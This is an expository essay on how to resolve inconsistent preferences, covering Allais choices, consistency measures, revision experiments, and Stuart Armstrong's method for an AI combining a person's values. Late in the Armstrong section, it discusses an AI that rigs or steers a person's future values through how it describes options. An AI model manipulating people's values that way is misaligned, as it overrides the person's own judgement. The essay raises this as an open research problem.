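In experiments, people tend to prefer G1 to G2 but G4 to G3. Suppose Ana does too. Let nothing have utility 0, $5 million utility 1, and $1 million utility v. Her preference for G1 over G2 requires

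v > 0.89v + 0.10, so v > 10/11.

Her preference for G4 over G3 requires

0.10 > 0.11v, so v < 10/11.

No utility function satisfies both. G1 and G2 share an 89% chance of $1 million, and G3 and G4 share an 89% chance of nothing. In both pairs, the remaining 11% is a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. By independence, the shared part shouldn't matter, so Ana should choose the safer option both times or the riskier one both times.

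Ana's preferences contain no cycle, because the ranking G1, G2, G4, G3 fits both of them. If we allow any ranking, her reversal count is zero. If we allow only rankings that come from expected utility, the nearest ones are G1, G2, G3, G4, which needs v above 10/11, and G2, G1, G4, G3, which needs v between 1/10 and 10/11. Each reverses one of her preferences, so we can't use the reversal count to decide which one Ana should give up. Setting v to exactly 10/11 turns both preferences into ties, which is no closer, because two ties take two edits, the same as one reversal.

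Even if Ana decides to keep G1 over G2, v could be anything between 10/11 and 1, so her choices between the four gambles leave many other choices undecided. For example, she should prefer a 95% chance of $5 million to a sure million if v is 0.92, but not if it is 0.99.

### Two ways to record preferences over gambles

niplav tries two ways of representing inconsistent preferences like these. One records only how strongly the person prefers each outcome to each other outcome. This is easy to work with, because HodgeRank, the least-squares fit, turns the strengths into a utility function. But it can't express many of the violations. To prefer G1 to G2, Ana must value the step from $1 million to $5 million at less than a tenth of the step from nothing to $1 million. To prefer G4 to G3, she must value it at more than a tenth. The graph has room for only one strength per pair of outcomes.

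The same problem arises with just two outcomes. In one of niplav's examples, a person prefers a 75% chance of X (and otherwise Y) to a 25% chance, but prefers a 30% chance of X to a 70% chance. The first preference implies that X is better than Y, and the second that Y is better than X. We could draw arrows in both directions between X and Y, but we couldn't tell from the graph which gambles the person prefers.

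The other representation lists the person's preferences between all possible gambles. This can express any violation, but the list is infinite and may have no short description. For instance, a person could prefer every gamble whose probability a computer can calculate to every gamble whose probability it can't. niplav found no method for making arbitrary preferences of this kind consistent.

### Searching only expected-utility rankings

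If there are finitely many gambles, we can still use the swaps index, which counts the better options a person passed over, but search only the rankings that some expected-utility function produces. Apesteguia and Ballester do this in an appendix.

Their example has four options, and independence requires the first to rank above the second exactly when the third ranks above the fourth. The Allais gambles fit this description, so we can use them to illustrate it. Suppose Ana makes ten choices:

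| Menu | Choice | Times |
|---|---|---|
| G1 and G2 | G1 | 4 |
| G1, G2 and G4 | G2 | 3 |
| G3 and G4 | G4 | 3 |

Without the restriction, the best ranking is G1, G2, G4, G3, which requires three swaps. Adding the restriction changes it to G2, G1, G4, G3, which requires four. Ana chose G1 more often than G2, but G2 now ranks higher because the restriction makes her choices of G4 over G3 count as evidence for G2 over G1 too. Keeping G1 above G2 would mean putting G3 above G4, for a total of six swaps.

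Unlike the reversal count, this method picks one of the two Allais choices to give up, but its pick depends partly on how often Ana faced each menu. If she had faced the first menu seven times and always chosen G1, the answer would switch to G1, G2, G3, G4.

Counting swaps doesn't work when a menu contains infinitely many options. For baskets of goods, Apesteguia and Ballester suggest measuring the volume of better options that the person passed over. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) point out in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* that Apesteguia and Ballester don't combine this measure with expected utility. A measure based on volume would also ignore any single option. In the earlier example of the person who dislikes gambling, we could treat A and B as equally good without increasing the measure.

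### The rational core

Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok extend the transitive core to gambles. Their rational core is the largest part of a person's preferences that satisfies independence and fits with the rest. To fit, it must meet this condition for any gambles p, q and r: if the person finds p at least as good as q and q at least as good as r, and at least one of these preferences is in the core, then the person also finds p at least as good as r.

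We can't always simply ask for the largest part that satisfies transitivity and independence, because there may be no such part. Ana's cycle of three jobs shows this with transitivity alone. Each of her three preferences is transitive by itself, but adding a second would break transitivity unless we also added a preference she doesn't have. That leaves three candidates, none of which contains the others.

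We can compute the rational core in two steps. We first take the transitive core. We then keep its ranking of p over q only if the ranking survives every mixture, so that for any third gamble r and any probability λ above zero,

λp + (1 − λ)r ranks at least as high as λq + (1 − λ)r.

The order of the steps matters, because imposing independence first can leave some pairs ranked that the rational core doesn't rank.

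The rational core usually keeps neither of the Allais preferences. If Ana's preferences are continuous, and slight changes can always make a gamble better or worse, then removing a part that two gambles share also leaves her core's ranking of them unchanged. If the core kept G1 over G2, removing the shared 89% chance of $1 million would put $1 million above a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Adding an 89% chance of nothing to both would then put G3 above G4. But Ana prefers G4 to G3, so the core can't contain G1 over G2. The same argument excludes G4 over G3.

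Under these conditions, and if the prizes lie in a limited range, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove that a list of utility functions represents the core, meaning that the core ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when every function on the list does. For example, if the list contains every value of v from 0.80 to 0.98, the core ranks a sure million above a 75% chance of $5 million and below a 99% chance, but doesn't rank it against a 90% chance. Like the range of salaries over which the transitive core couldn't rank Ana's jobs, this range shows how much her preferences leave open.

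They also apply the core to preference reversals, which psychologists found in the 1960s. In a reversal, a person chooses a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but asks a lower price to sell the first gamble than the second. The core never contains a reversal if the person's preferences satisfy the conditions above and are consistent with the rule that a better chance of more money is better. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok conclude that reversals probably come from comparisons people are unsure about. The proof doesn't establish this, because the core's lack of reversals follows from its transitivity and continuity, and someone could be quite confident of both their choice and their prices.

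### Adjusting the odds

Echenique and colleagues measure distance by how much a person would have to misjudge the odds. They let the person's beliefs differ from one choice to the next, but require a single utility function to explain all the choices. Their measure, e, is the smallest number for which such a utility function exists when the odds the person believes in each choice are within a factor of 1 + e of the true odds. They prove that e is the same if the person misperceives relative prices, or if random shocks change the utility of money, instead of the person misjudging the odds.

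Suppose someone divides 90 points between two accounts, and a coin toss decides which account pays out. A unit costs 2 points in the first account and 1 in the second. The person buys 40 units in the first and 10 in the second. This is a mistake, because buying 10 in the first and 40 in the second would give the same gamble for 60 points. But a single choice can't form a cycle, so Afriat's index, which measures how much we have to cut budgets to remove cycles, is zero.

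Echenique and colleagues assume that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. The 40th unit in the first account is then worth no more than the 10th in the second, yet it costs twice as much. The purchase makes sense only if the person thinks the first account is at least twice as likely to pay out, so 1 + e = 2 and e = 1.

They applied the measure to three online experiments in which people made 25 choices of this kind. Only five people were fully consistent with expected utility. Among the other 3,719, the median e was 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 in the three experiments. To explain the typical person's choices, we have to suppose that they sometimes treated a coin toss as if one side were more than three times as likely as the other.

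Many people with no cycles were still far from expected utility. Among people with a perfect score on Afriat's index, e varied about as much as it did in the whole sample. People who were younger, were working, or scored better on reasoning tests were closer to expected utility on average.

Because e has to cover a person's worst choice, one careless click can raise it a lot. Echenique and colleagues recalculated it after dropping each person's one or two worst choices, and the general patterns stayed the same. The assumption about extra units also excludes people who enjoy risk, so they could satisfy all four axioms and still score badly. Polisson and colleagues adapted Afriat's index to expected utility without this assumption. The two measures often disagree. Some people are close to expected utility on e but far from it on the adapted index, and for others it is the reverse.

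Echenique and colleagues also tested whether each person might be maximizing expected utility while misperceiving prices. They rejected this for at most 30%, 11% and 21% of people in the three experiments. These figures depend heavily on how large we assume the misperceptions can be, and failing to reject expected utility is weak evidence that someone follows it.

Applied to the Allais choices alone, the same idea gives an unexpected e of zero, because Ana would be indifferent in both pairs if v were exactly 10/11, and the measure accepts any choice that is tied for best. To measure her inconsistency, we need to know how strongly she holds each preference. Suppose we vary the chance of winning $5 million within the 11% that differs between the gambles, and find that Ana is indifferent at 98% in the pair with the sure million and at 80% in the other pair.

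Her answers put v at 0.98 and 0.80. Least squares would average them to get v = 0.89, which is below 10/11, so Ana should choose the riskier gamble in both pairs. If we compare odds instead, her answers are 49 to 1 and 4 to 1. The smallest adjustment that reconciles them gives odds of 14 to 1, which differ from each answer by a factor of 3.5. This makes e = 2.5 and v = 14/15, or about 0.93, which is above 10/11, so she should choose the safer gamble in both pairs. Which gambles she should choose therefore depends on how we measure distance.

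### Is expected utility the right standard?

niplav reports finding no academic work on how to turn inconsistent preferences into consistent ones in this sense. That is true only of the problem in its most general form, where a person may have any preferences at all over infinitely many gambles and we want the nearest complete set that satisfies all four axioms. For a finite list of gambles, Apesteguia and Ballester had published a method by 2014. The rational core gives a partial answer for infinitely many gambles, and Echenique and colleagues measure the distance for a common type of choice. On distances in general, Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, propose alternatives to Kemeny's distance based on what preferences imply for choices.

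All the methods for gambles treat a violation of independence as something to remove. If we required only completeness and transitivity, Ana's Allais preferences would already be consistent. niplav gives a 57% chance that a better theory will replace the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

Ana could also keep expected utility and describe the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million might feel worse to her than winning nothing in a gamble she would probably have lost. Suppose v is 0.9 and this regret lowers the utility of winning nothing with G2 from 0 to −0.2. The expected utility of G2 is then 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.10 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.899, just below G1's 0.9. G3 has 0.099 and G4 has 0.1, so both of her choices maximize expected utility, and her distance from consistency is zero.

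As with Maurice, who thought it cowardly to stay at home rather than go mountaineering, this works only if it's reasonable to care about the difference. Most people would probably accept that regret is unpleasant, but it's less clear that Ana should let a 1% chance of it decide what she does with a million dollars. If she thinks she shouldn't, one of her two choices is a mistake, and she may be able to work out which by thinking about it, even though counting reversals doesn't show it.

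## Can the person settle the inconsistency instead of a formula?

We can show a person the conflict and ask which preference they would give up. Experimenters have done this since the 1960s. Many people change their choices when they see that two of them clash, but many others leave the conflict unresolved, and the result depends partly on how the experimenter asks.

### Early experiments

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, trace this work back to MacCrimmon (1968), who had business executives make a set of choices and read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory. He then discussed the principles with them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices. Most of their choices fitted the principles either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he had unintentionally steered the executives.

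Later experiments replaced the conversation with written arguments. Most concerned independence, the axiom that Ana's Allais choices violate. Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave people an Allais problem and an Ellsberg problem, a similar puzzle in which some of the odds are unknown. In one of their experiments, people read an argument for each of the two opposing choices before deciding. They rated the argument against independence as more convincing in both problems, yet most of them followed expected utility in the Allais problem. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) report in *When Choices Are Mistakes* that Slovic and Tversky saw few people revise their choices, even after explaining to them how they had violated the axiom.

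Other results were just as mixed. Moskowitz (1974) found a small shift towards expected utility after people read one argument on each side. MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) asked people to rate 20 rules. People typically rated the rules that conflict with standard theory higher, and their choices often contradicted their own ratings. Eli (2017) trained people to understand three rules: the independence axiom, one that supports Allais's pattern of choices, and one that supports the reverse pattern. Among those who understood all three, the largest group made the Allais choices, so people can understand independence and still not follow it.

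### Choosing a rule first

In most of these studies, the experimenter explained the principle after people had broken it, so they may have revised their choices out of embarrassment. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which principles they wanted to follow before they made any choices. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered rules for choosing between gambles with prizes of up to $30. Coloured circles stood for the gambles, so nobody knew which gambles a rule would apply to. Participants could let a rule make a choice for them or make it themselves, and either decision could determine their pay.

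On average, about 85% of people accepted each of the six standard rules. The figure was 83% for both transitivity and independence. To check that people weren't just agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. For example, the opposite of transitivity says that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A. On average, only 11% accepted these opposite rules.

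Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because they were likely to produce violations. Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

When someone broke a rule they had accepted, they saw the rule and their conflicting choices on one screen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

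| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

These are shares of conflicts, not of people, so someone with ten conflicts counts ten times. Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person wouldn't keep it once they understood it. By that standard, most violations of transitivity were mistakes. People dropped transitivity in only two of the 41 cases, while independence had much less support.

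Some people may have left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. Conflicts were left unresolved in 31% of cases the first time people had to reconsider a given rule and 40% the last time, though this increase could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where people paid $1 to choose for themselves instead of following a rule, the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. But a person can also accept a rule in general and want an exception in one case, and we can't tell from the data how often this happened.

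Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only independence and its opposite. Three-quarters accepted independence and a quarter accepted its opposite. When their choices broke the rule they had accepted, they responded in almost the same way to both rules:

| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
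| Opposite of independence | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck think people paid less attention online. But if people will change their choices to fit even an unappealing rule like the opposite of independence, a change that fits independence is weak evidence of what they really want. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the rule (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often.

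Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against comparing their rules with each other, because some rules had more questions than others and some violations may matter more. Varaine's replication examines differences between the rules. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, also ask people about both rules and gambles before letting them revise. The paper's 2026 update counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that test whether violations are mistakes.

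### Ranking the options in a cycle

The most direct evidence on cycles comes from Benjamin and colleagues, who asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students did it again. In part of each session, the students compared five investment plans in pairs, three times over, with the plans described differently each time. If a student's choices formed a cycle, the researchers showed the student the three, four or five plans involved and asked for a ranking. The student could also tick a box that read "I do not want to rank these options!"

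Over both sessions, the 237 returning students faced 591 such screens and ranked the plans in 431 cases (73%). In the other 160 cases, they gave these reasons:

- 46% didn't know which plan they preferred.
- 20% said they felt like a character from an earlier question, who won a game show and preferred the first prize to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.
- 15% found the plans equally good.
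- 14% found it too hard to rank them.
- 6% gave another reason.

So students defended a cycle as their real preference in about 32 cases, or 5% of the total. This is far fewer than we might expect from their answers at the start of the session, when more than half said they could imagine feeling like the game show winner.

Among the returning students, cycles fell from 38% of the possible number at the start to 5% at the end of the second session. Part of this fall was automatic, because when a student ranked the plans, the program replaced their pairwise choices with ones that matched the ranking. Comparing the starts of the two sessions is more informative. Students averaged 1.1 cycles each at the start of the first session and 0.8 at the start of the second.

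Benjamin and colleagues also looked for conflicts between choices that offered the same plans described differently. Students made their choices match 46% of the time when shown such a conflict, but changed their choices only 2% of the time when shown two that already matched. The invitation to revise therefore wasn't enough by itself to make people change their answers.

One kind of conflict didn't become less common. Some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had first turned down a safe plan. This happened in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. The students may have had a reason, much as Ana might regret winning nothing after turning down a sure million.

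People can remove almost all of their cycles in two separate sessions and still end up with noticeably different preferences. Before reconsidering, the students made the same choice in both sessions 68% of the time, and afterwards 72%. Random choices would have matched about half the time. Four-fifths of the students faced different amounts of money in the second session, which could explain some of the changes. But even when the amounts were the same, 22% of their final choices differed between sessions.

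### Pressure and the order of questions

People may revise because they think the experimenter wants them to. In their experiment, Benjamin and colleagues told students on screen that they chose one option in one question "but" a different option in another. They later decided that "and" would have been better, because "but" hints at an error. They also gave matching options the same letters in different questions, which may have suggested that the answers should match.

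Benjamin and colleagues suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design creates pressure too. People see a simple, attractive rule such as independence on the screen, without any reason to break it, such as regret. Offering the opposite rules doesn't solve this, because they give people no good reason to reject the standard ones.

We can avoid most of this pressure by letting people revise their choices without mentioning any principle. Breig and Feldman (2021) had people make 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some. On a scale where 1 is full consistency with expected utility, the average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the possible improvement. So some of the movement towards consistency doesn't depend on telling people about a rule.

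The order of the questions can also affect Ana's final ranking. Suppose the recruiter reminds her that she prefers A to B and B to C, and asks whether she still prefers C to A. If she reverses that last preference, her ranking is A, B, C. If he instead reminds her that she prefers B to C and C to A, and asks about A and B, she may end up with B, C, A. Reminding her that she prefers C to A and A to B, and asking about B and C, could give C, A, B. These three rankings tied when we counted reversals, and the recruiter could get any of them by choosing which two preferences to treat as settled.

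Nielsen and Rehbeck's screen partly has this problem, because it shows the option the rule implies in place of one the person chose, although the person can change their other choices. Benjamin and colleagues avoid it for cycles by showing all the plans at once. But their ranking screen doesn't allow ties, and a new ranking can conflict with choices the student made when the plans were described differently.

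Both teams randomised the order of their questions. This keeps the averages from depending on any one order, but it doesn't show that each person would have reached the same answer if the questions had come in a different order.

### Do people move to the nearest consistent set?

These experiments report how many conflicts people resolved, but none seems to have tested whether people did so by changing as few preferences as possible.

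The rankings that Benjamin and colleagues collected could provide a test. In a cycle of three plans, as with Ana's three jobs, three of the six possible rankings tie for nearest, so students who ranked the plans at random would pick one of those three half the time.

Cycles of four plans would give a sharper test. If no plan beats all the others or loses to all of them, exactly one of the 24 possible rankings overturns only one choice. Ana's choices fit this pattern when she preferred B and C to D, and D to A. Students who ranked at random would pick that ranking, the nearest one, only about 4% of the time.

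Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. Students might choose the nearest ranking because it corrects an error, or because they don't like changing their answers. If they chose a more distant one, they might have reconsidered the plans and found that several of their first choices were wrong.

Benjamin and colleagues tested whether people revise towards the choices they made when the plans were described more simply, and found no sign that they do.

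### Combining values by weight and endorsement

Asking a person about every conflict would take too long if they had thousands of preferences. We could instead ask which of their values they approve of, and use the answers in a calculation. Stuart Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes a method like this for an AI that infers one person's values and combines them into a single utility function to act on.

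Armstrong says he is aiming for an adequate method, not an elegant one. He wants a result that isn't disastrous by the person's current values, and he wants a strong value to have a strong influence unless the person's other values firmly oppose it.

In his main example, a person likes bacon but also wants to stay slim. Each goal has a score. If the person always eats bacon, the bacon score is 1 and the slimness score is 0. If they never eat it, the scores are reversed.

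A value is a statement the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon". Its weight, from 0 to 100, is how much the person accepts it. Endorsement, from −1 to 1, is how much a person approves or disapproves of having one of their own values or goals. Armstrong records it separately for each value that the approval or disapproval comes from. To find a goal's weight, we multiply each value's weight by the endorsement of the goal that comes from that value, then add up the results.

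Armstrong doesn't give weights, so the numbers here and below are only illustrations. Suppose "I like eating bacon" has a weight of 40 and fully endorses the bacon goal, and "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 60 and fully endorses the slimness goal. Suppose also that eating bacon occasionally scores 0.7 on both goals.

| Habit | Bacon score | Slimness score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always eats bacon | 1 | 0 | 40 |
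| Occasionally eats bacon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70 |
| Never eats bacon | 0 | 1 | 60 |

The AI would help the person eat bacon occasionally.

Suppose the person also thinks "I'm not worried about my weight". This value has a weight of 50 and an endorsement of −1 for the slimness goal, so it lowers that goal's weight from 60 to 10. The totals become 40 for always eating bacon, 35 for eating it occasionally and 10 for never eating it, so the person should always eat it.

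If the new value had a weight of 80, the slimness goal would come out at −20. Armstrong sets it to zero instead, because someone who doesn't care about their weight isn't trying to get fat. Disapproval can therefore cancel a goal but never reverse it. In the comments on *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he distinguishes "I want to be thin", which endorses the slimness goal, and "I want to be fat", which endorses its opposite, from "I don't want to care about my weight", which disapproves of both.

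### Values the person hasn't formed yet

Suppose the person could have liposuction at no cost, and so eat all the bacon they liked and stay slim. They have never thought about liposuction, so the value "I want to avoid liposuction" has a weight of zero. Their opinion may depend on how they first hear about it. They will oppose it if the description starts by saying that lazy people can cheat this way, but accept it if it starts by saying that efficient people can optimise this way.

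Armstrong proposes using the average weight the value would have in the future, counting only futures in which the person forms an opinion without undue influence from the AI. He discounts later weights and suggests a factor of 0.999 per day, so a weight one year from now counts about 69% as much as one today.

Suppose we ignore this discount, and the value has a weight of 80 in half of these futures and 0 in the other half, for an average of 40. With our original weights for bacon and slimness, always eating bacon and having liposuction scores 40 + 60 − 40 = 60. Eating bacon occasionally without liposuction scores 70, so it is still better. But if the person accepts liposuction in more than five-eighths of the futures, the average drops below 30 and liposuction wins. The answer depends on which futures the AI includes and the probabilities it gives them.

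Armstrong uses future weights for the person's other values too, so that the AI can correct mistakes. Someone may want to be slim because they think it will make them happier, and then find that it doesn't. The AI would give less weight to slimness and more to happiness. But it would also lower the weight of slimness if it expected the person to find dieting unpleasant and give up. The person may not have learned anything about what they want, and the AI would be treating a failure of willpower as a change of values.

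### Values about other values

People also have values about their values. Someone who thinks short-term pleasures matter less somewhat disapproves of liking bacon. If two values affect each other's weight, we can't calculate either weight without already knowing the other.

Armstrong avoids this by putting the values in order and adjusting each one using only those before it. The first value keeps its own weight. We adjust each later value's weight by adding to it each earlier value's adjusted weight times that earlier value's endorsement of the later one. If the result is negative, we set it to zero. We do this for every possible order and average the results.

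Suppose "I should enjoy life now" has a weight of 40 and "I should plan for the long term" has a weight of 60, and each has an endorsement of −0.5 for the other.

| Order | Enjoy life now | Plan for the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment first | 40 | 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40 |
| Planning first | 40 − 0.5 × 60 = 10 | 60 |
| Average | 25 | 50 |

One commenter suggests adjusting all the weights at once and repeating this until they settle. In this example they settle at about 13 for enjoyment and 53 for planning. But they don't always settle. If both values had a weight of 50 and an endorsement of −1 for each other, the weights would alternate between 50 and 0 forever, while averaging over the orders would give 25 each.

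When only one of the two values disapproves of the other, averaging usually halves the effect of that disapproval, even though there is no circle to avoid. This is because the disapproving value comes first in only half of the orders. The number of orders also grows as fast as the number of rankings did earlier, so with 20 values a program would have to use a sample of them.

Armstrong later proposed a different approach. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, it sorts preferences by level, with preferences about other preferences at higher levels, and combines them from the top down. This should let a person's higher-level disapproval of a preference have its full effect.

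### How this differs from minimising a distance

When we minimise a distance, a preference counts for more if it is stronger or the person acts on it more often. But in Armstrong's method, a value the person often acts on can lose because they disapprove of it.

Suppose someone eats bacon on 27 of 30 mornings. The nearest ranking puts bacon first, because putting it second would conflict with 27 choices instead of 3. In Armstrong's method, the AI also uses these choices, as evidence of how much the person likes bacon. Suppose it gives "I like eating bacon" a weight of 40 and "I want to keep slim" a weight of 30. The person also believes "I shouldn't care so much about food", which has a weight of 60 and an endorsement of −0.5 for liking bacon. Averaging over the orders lowers the weight of liking bacon to (40 + 10)/2 = 25. This is less than the 30 for keeping slim, so never eating bacon beats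 always eating it.

If the person ate bacon on all 30 mornings, their choices would be consistent, and the nearest ranking would match those choices. Armstrong's method could still lead to the conclusion that they should stop. It can therefore correct a mistake that someone makes every time, which neither the nearest ranking nor the transitive core can do.

Suppose Ana prefers A to B and B to C because of prestige, and C to A because C pays the most. Ranking by weighted reversal cost puts C last, but Armstrong's method could put C first if she strongly disapproves of caring about prestige.

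The method doesn't need a separate step to remove cycles, because a weighted sum of goals gives each outcome a single number.

### Problems that Armstrong raises

Armstrong acknowledges that his framework relies on arbitrary choices. He sets aside one of them, how to scale the goals. Scoring slimness from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 would make it count twice as much, although the person's values would be the same.

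He suggests letting people's values change the framework, so that someone who dislikes one way of combining values could give more weight to another. But the AI needs an initial framework to calculate how much those opinions count, and in his version the opinions can't change how it calculates future weights. He also doubts that many people have strong views about the method, and suspects that those who do are mostly trying to protect a particular value.

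Manipulation is harder to deal with. The person's future values depend partly on what the AI does, so the AI could change the answer by choosing how to describe liposuction to them. Armstrong therefore excludes futures in which the AI has rigged the person's values. But he hasn't defined rigging, and he calls this a critical problem. We can't simply exclude all influence, because every description of liposuction will probably influence the person.

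The AI could have a reason to manipulate people even when it predicts their values correctly. Suppose a value is equally likely to end up with a weight of 0 or 100. The AI uses 50, which will be wrong either way. If the person also wants their values to agree with the AI's calculation, the AI can satisfy that wish by pushing their values towards 50.

Averaging also suits some people badly. Armstrong mentions people who believe that only the world's total well-being matters. Some of them would strongly prefer a utility function based entirely on that view to one based 99.99% on it, so an average that gave even a tiny weight to anything else would be a serious loss to them.

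Some people will reject whatever the AI calculates, because they don't want it telling them what they value. Armstrong calls this problem "You're not the boss of me!" and isn't sure how to solve it. Armstrong thinks the AI may as well ignore the objection if the person would object equally to every answer. If they would object more to some answers than to others, the AI could treat the objection as one more value to weigh against the rest. The first suggestion seems hasty to me, because someone who objects equally to every answer may be asking the AI not to choose one for them.

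## Why should the nearest set have any authority?

Suppose a program ranks Ana's jobs A, B, C because this reverses only her weakest preference, the one for C over A. She could agree with the arithmetic and still ask why she should turn down C for A. One answer is that she has to give up some preference to be consistent, and this ranking overrules her least. Another is that people make errors, and the nearest ranking is the best estimate of what she really values.

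These answers can favor different rankings. Suppose Ana read the salaries for A and C off the recruiter's letters, so her chance of error in that comparison is only 1%. It is 10% for B over C and 30% for A over B, where she was guessing about prestige. If we weight each preference by the log odds that it is right, as we did earlier when error rates varied, the weights are about 4.6 for C over A, 2.2 for B over C and 0.8 for A over B. The best estimate of her true ranking is then B, C, A, which reverses her strongest preference, A over B. The ranking that overrules her least puts A first.

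So anyone who appeals to nearness has to decide whether to respect Ana's preferences or correct her errors. Only correcting her errors requires her to have a true ranking.

### Is everything already worth the same?

The researcher Katja Grace doubts that an inconsistent person has any reason to become more consistent. Suppose someone is always indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. Then $1 is as good to them as an apple, which is as good as $2. Repeating this step makes any amount of money as good as any other, and four apples as good as two. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to this person, it is worth both one apple and two, so the inconsistency also affects the value of bread.

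Grace compares this to logic, where everything follows from a contradiction. If everything is equally good, becoming more consistent is no better than becoming less so. She isn't sure that every inconsistency spreads this far, and she notes that slightly inconsistent people don't think they are indifferent between everything.

A distance avoids the conclusion because it counts only the preferences a person holds, not everything we can derive from them. Grace's derivation assumes that indifference is transitive, but this person's isn't. Suppose they have compared every whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10, both with an apple and without one. They have 110 preferences for more money over less. They would also swap the apple for either $1 or $2, whatever amount they already have, which gives 19 ties within this range. Making everything equally good would turn all 110 preferences into ties, while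 valuing the apple at $1 keeps all 110 and breaks only 9 of the ties.

But this reply depends on which options are listed. Valuing the apple at $2 breaks 10 ties, and it does worse than $1 only because the list stops at $10. If the only options are $1, $2 and an apple, making all three equal takes one edit, as does valuing the apple at $1 or at $2, so complete indifference is one of the nearest answers. niplav rejected complete indifference because it discards too much of the original structure, but this smaller example has little structure to discard.

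Part of Grace's question also remains unanswered. Nearness alone would favor leaving a person's preferences as they are, since the distance would then be zero. We need some other reason to make them consistent.

The usual argument for consistency is the money pump, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that it is enough. A person cares about each preference in a cycle, so removing any of them means giving up something they care about. Suppose the recruiter charges Ana only $1 a trade, or $3 for a full circuit. To avoid losing $3 by staying with A, she has to refuse C, which she says is worth $1,000 more to her. She could instead keep her preferences, choose one job and stick with it. Carlsmith still thinks there are strong arguments for transitivity.

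### Something must go, but what?

Suppose Ana does want to be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate but that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that he shouldn't hold both. *The Essence of Structural Irrationality* (Fink 2023) lists cyclic preferences among the standard cases of this kind of irrationality, where the fault lies in the combination.

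John Broome treats requirements of consistency as applying to the whole combination of preferences. Ana breaks the requirement by having all three preferences, and she could meet it by reversing any one of them. Consistency therefore gives her no reason to choose the ranking A, B, C over B, C, A.

Broome does think some ways of becoming consistent are wrong. If someone believes they ought to exercise but doesn't intend to, they shouldn't drop the belief because they lack the intention. But a belief and an intention are different kinds of attitude. Ana's cycle consists of three preferences, so she can't decide which one to change by looking at what kind of attitude each is.

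In *State or process requirements?* (2007), the philosopher Niko Kolodny suggests that the requirements govern how people change their minds, while Broome thinks they govern the attitudes people have at a given time. A rule about changing one's mind could direct Ana to revise a particular preference, for example one she already thought she had too little reason for. It wouldn't help if all three preferences seemed equally well supported.

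Cycles may also be easier to live with than contradictions. As Carlsmith points out, nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, but a person can act on cyclic preferences whenever they choose between two options. They need some further rule only when all three options in a cycle are available.

A defender of nearness can accept all of this and add a second principle. Consistency requires Ana to give up something, and respect for her views is a reason to give up as little as possible. Neither principle alone is enough to choose a ranking, but together they can be.

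That seems reasonable as a default, although it ignores Ana's reasons for each preference. Suppose she values A at $6,000 more than B because she heard a false rumour that B was about to close. A over B is still her strongest preference, so minimising the weighted reversal cost preserves it, even though she has more reason to reconsider it than any of the others.

### Is there a consistent person inside?

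Calling Ana's cycle an error assumes there is something for her to be wrong about. Many behavioural economists make this assumption when they use preference purification, which means working out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats people as rational agents trapped inside a psychological shell. They argue that nobody has explained how the inner agent would arrive at consistent preferences.

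In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had just received a mug and could sell it wanted $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. If one person gave both answers, the least-squares value would be $5.12, which the person didn't give in either situation.

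Better reasoning might not make a person's preferences consistent. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent on the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine which is better, he makes no mistake by following his inclination and taking whichever is at the front. If rationality required him to have a fixed preference, he could make one up, but we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

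Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more for the same energy because the tariffs are complicated. We can rank those tariffs objectively by price, but we have no such ranking for Ana's jobs.

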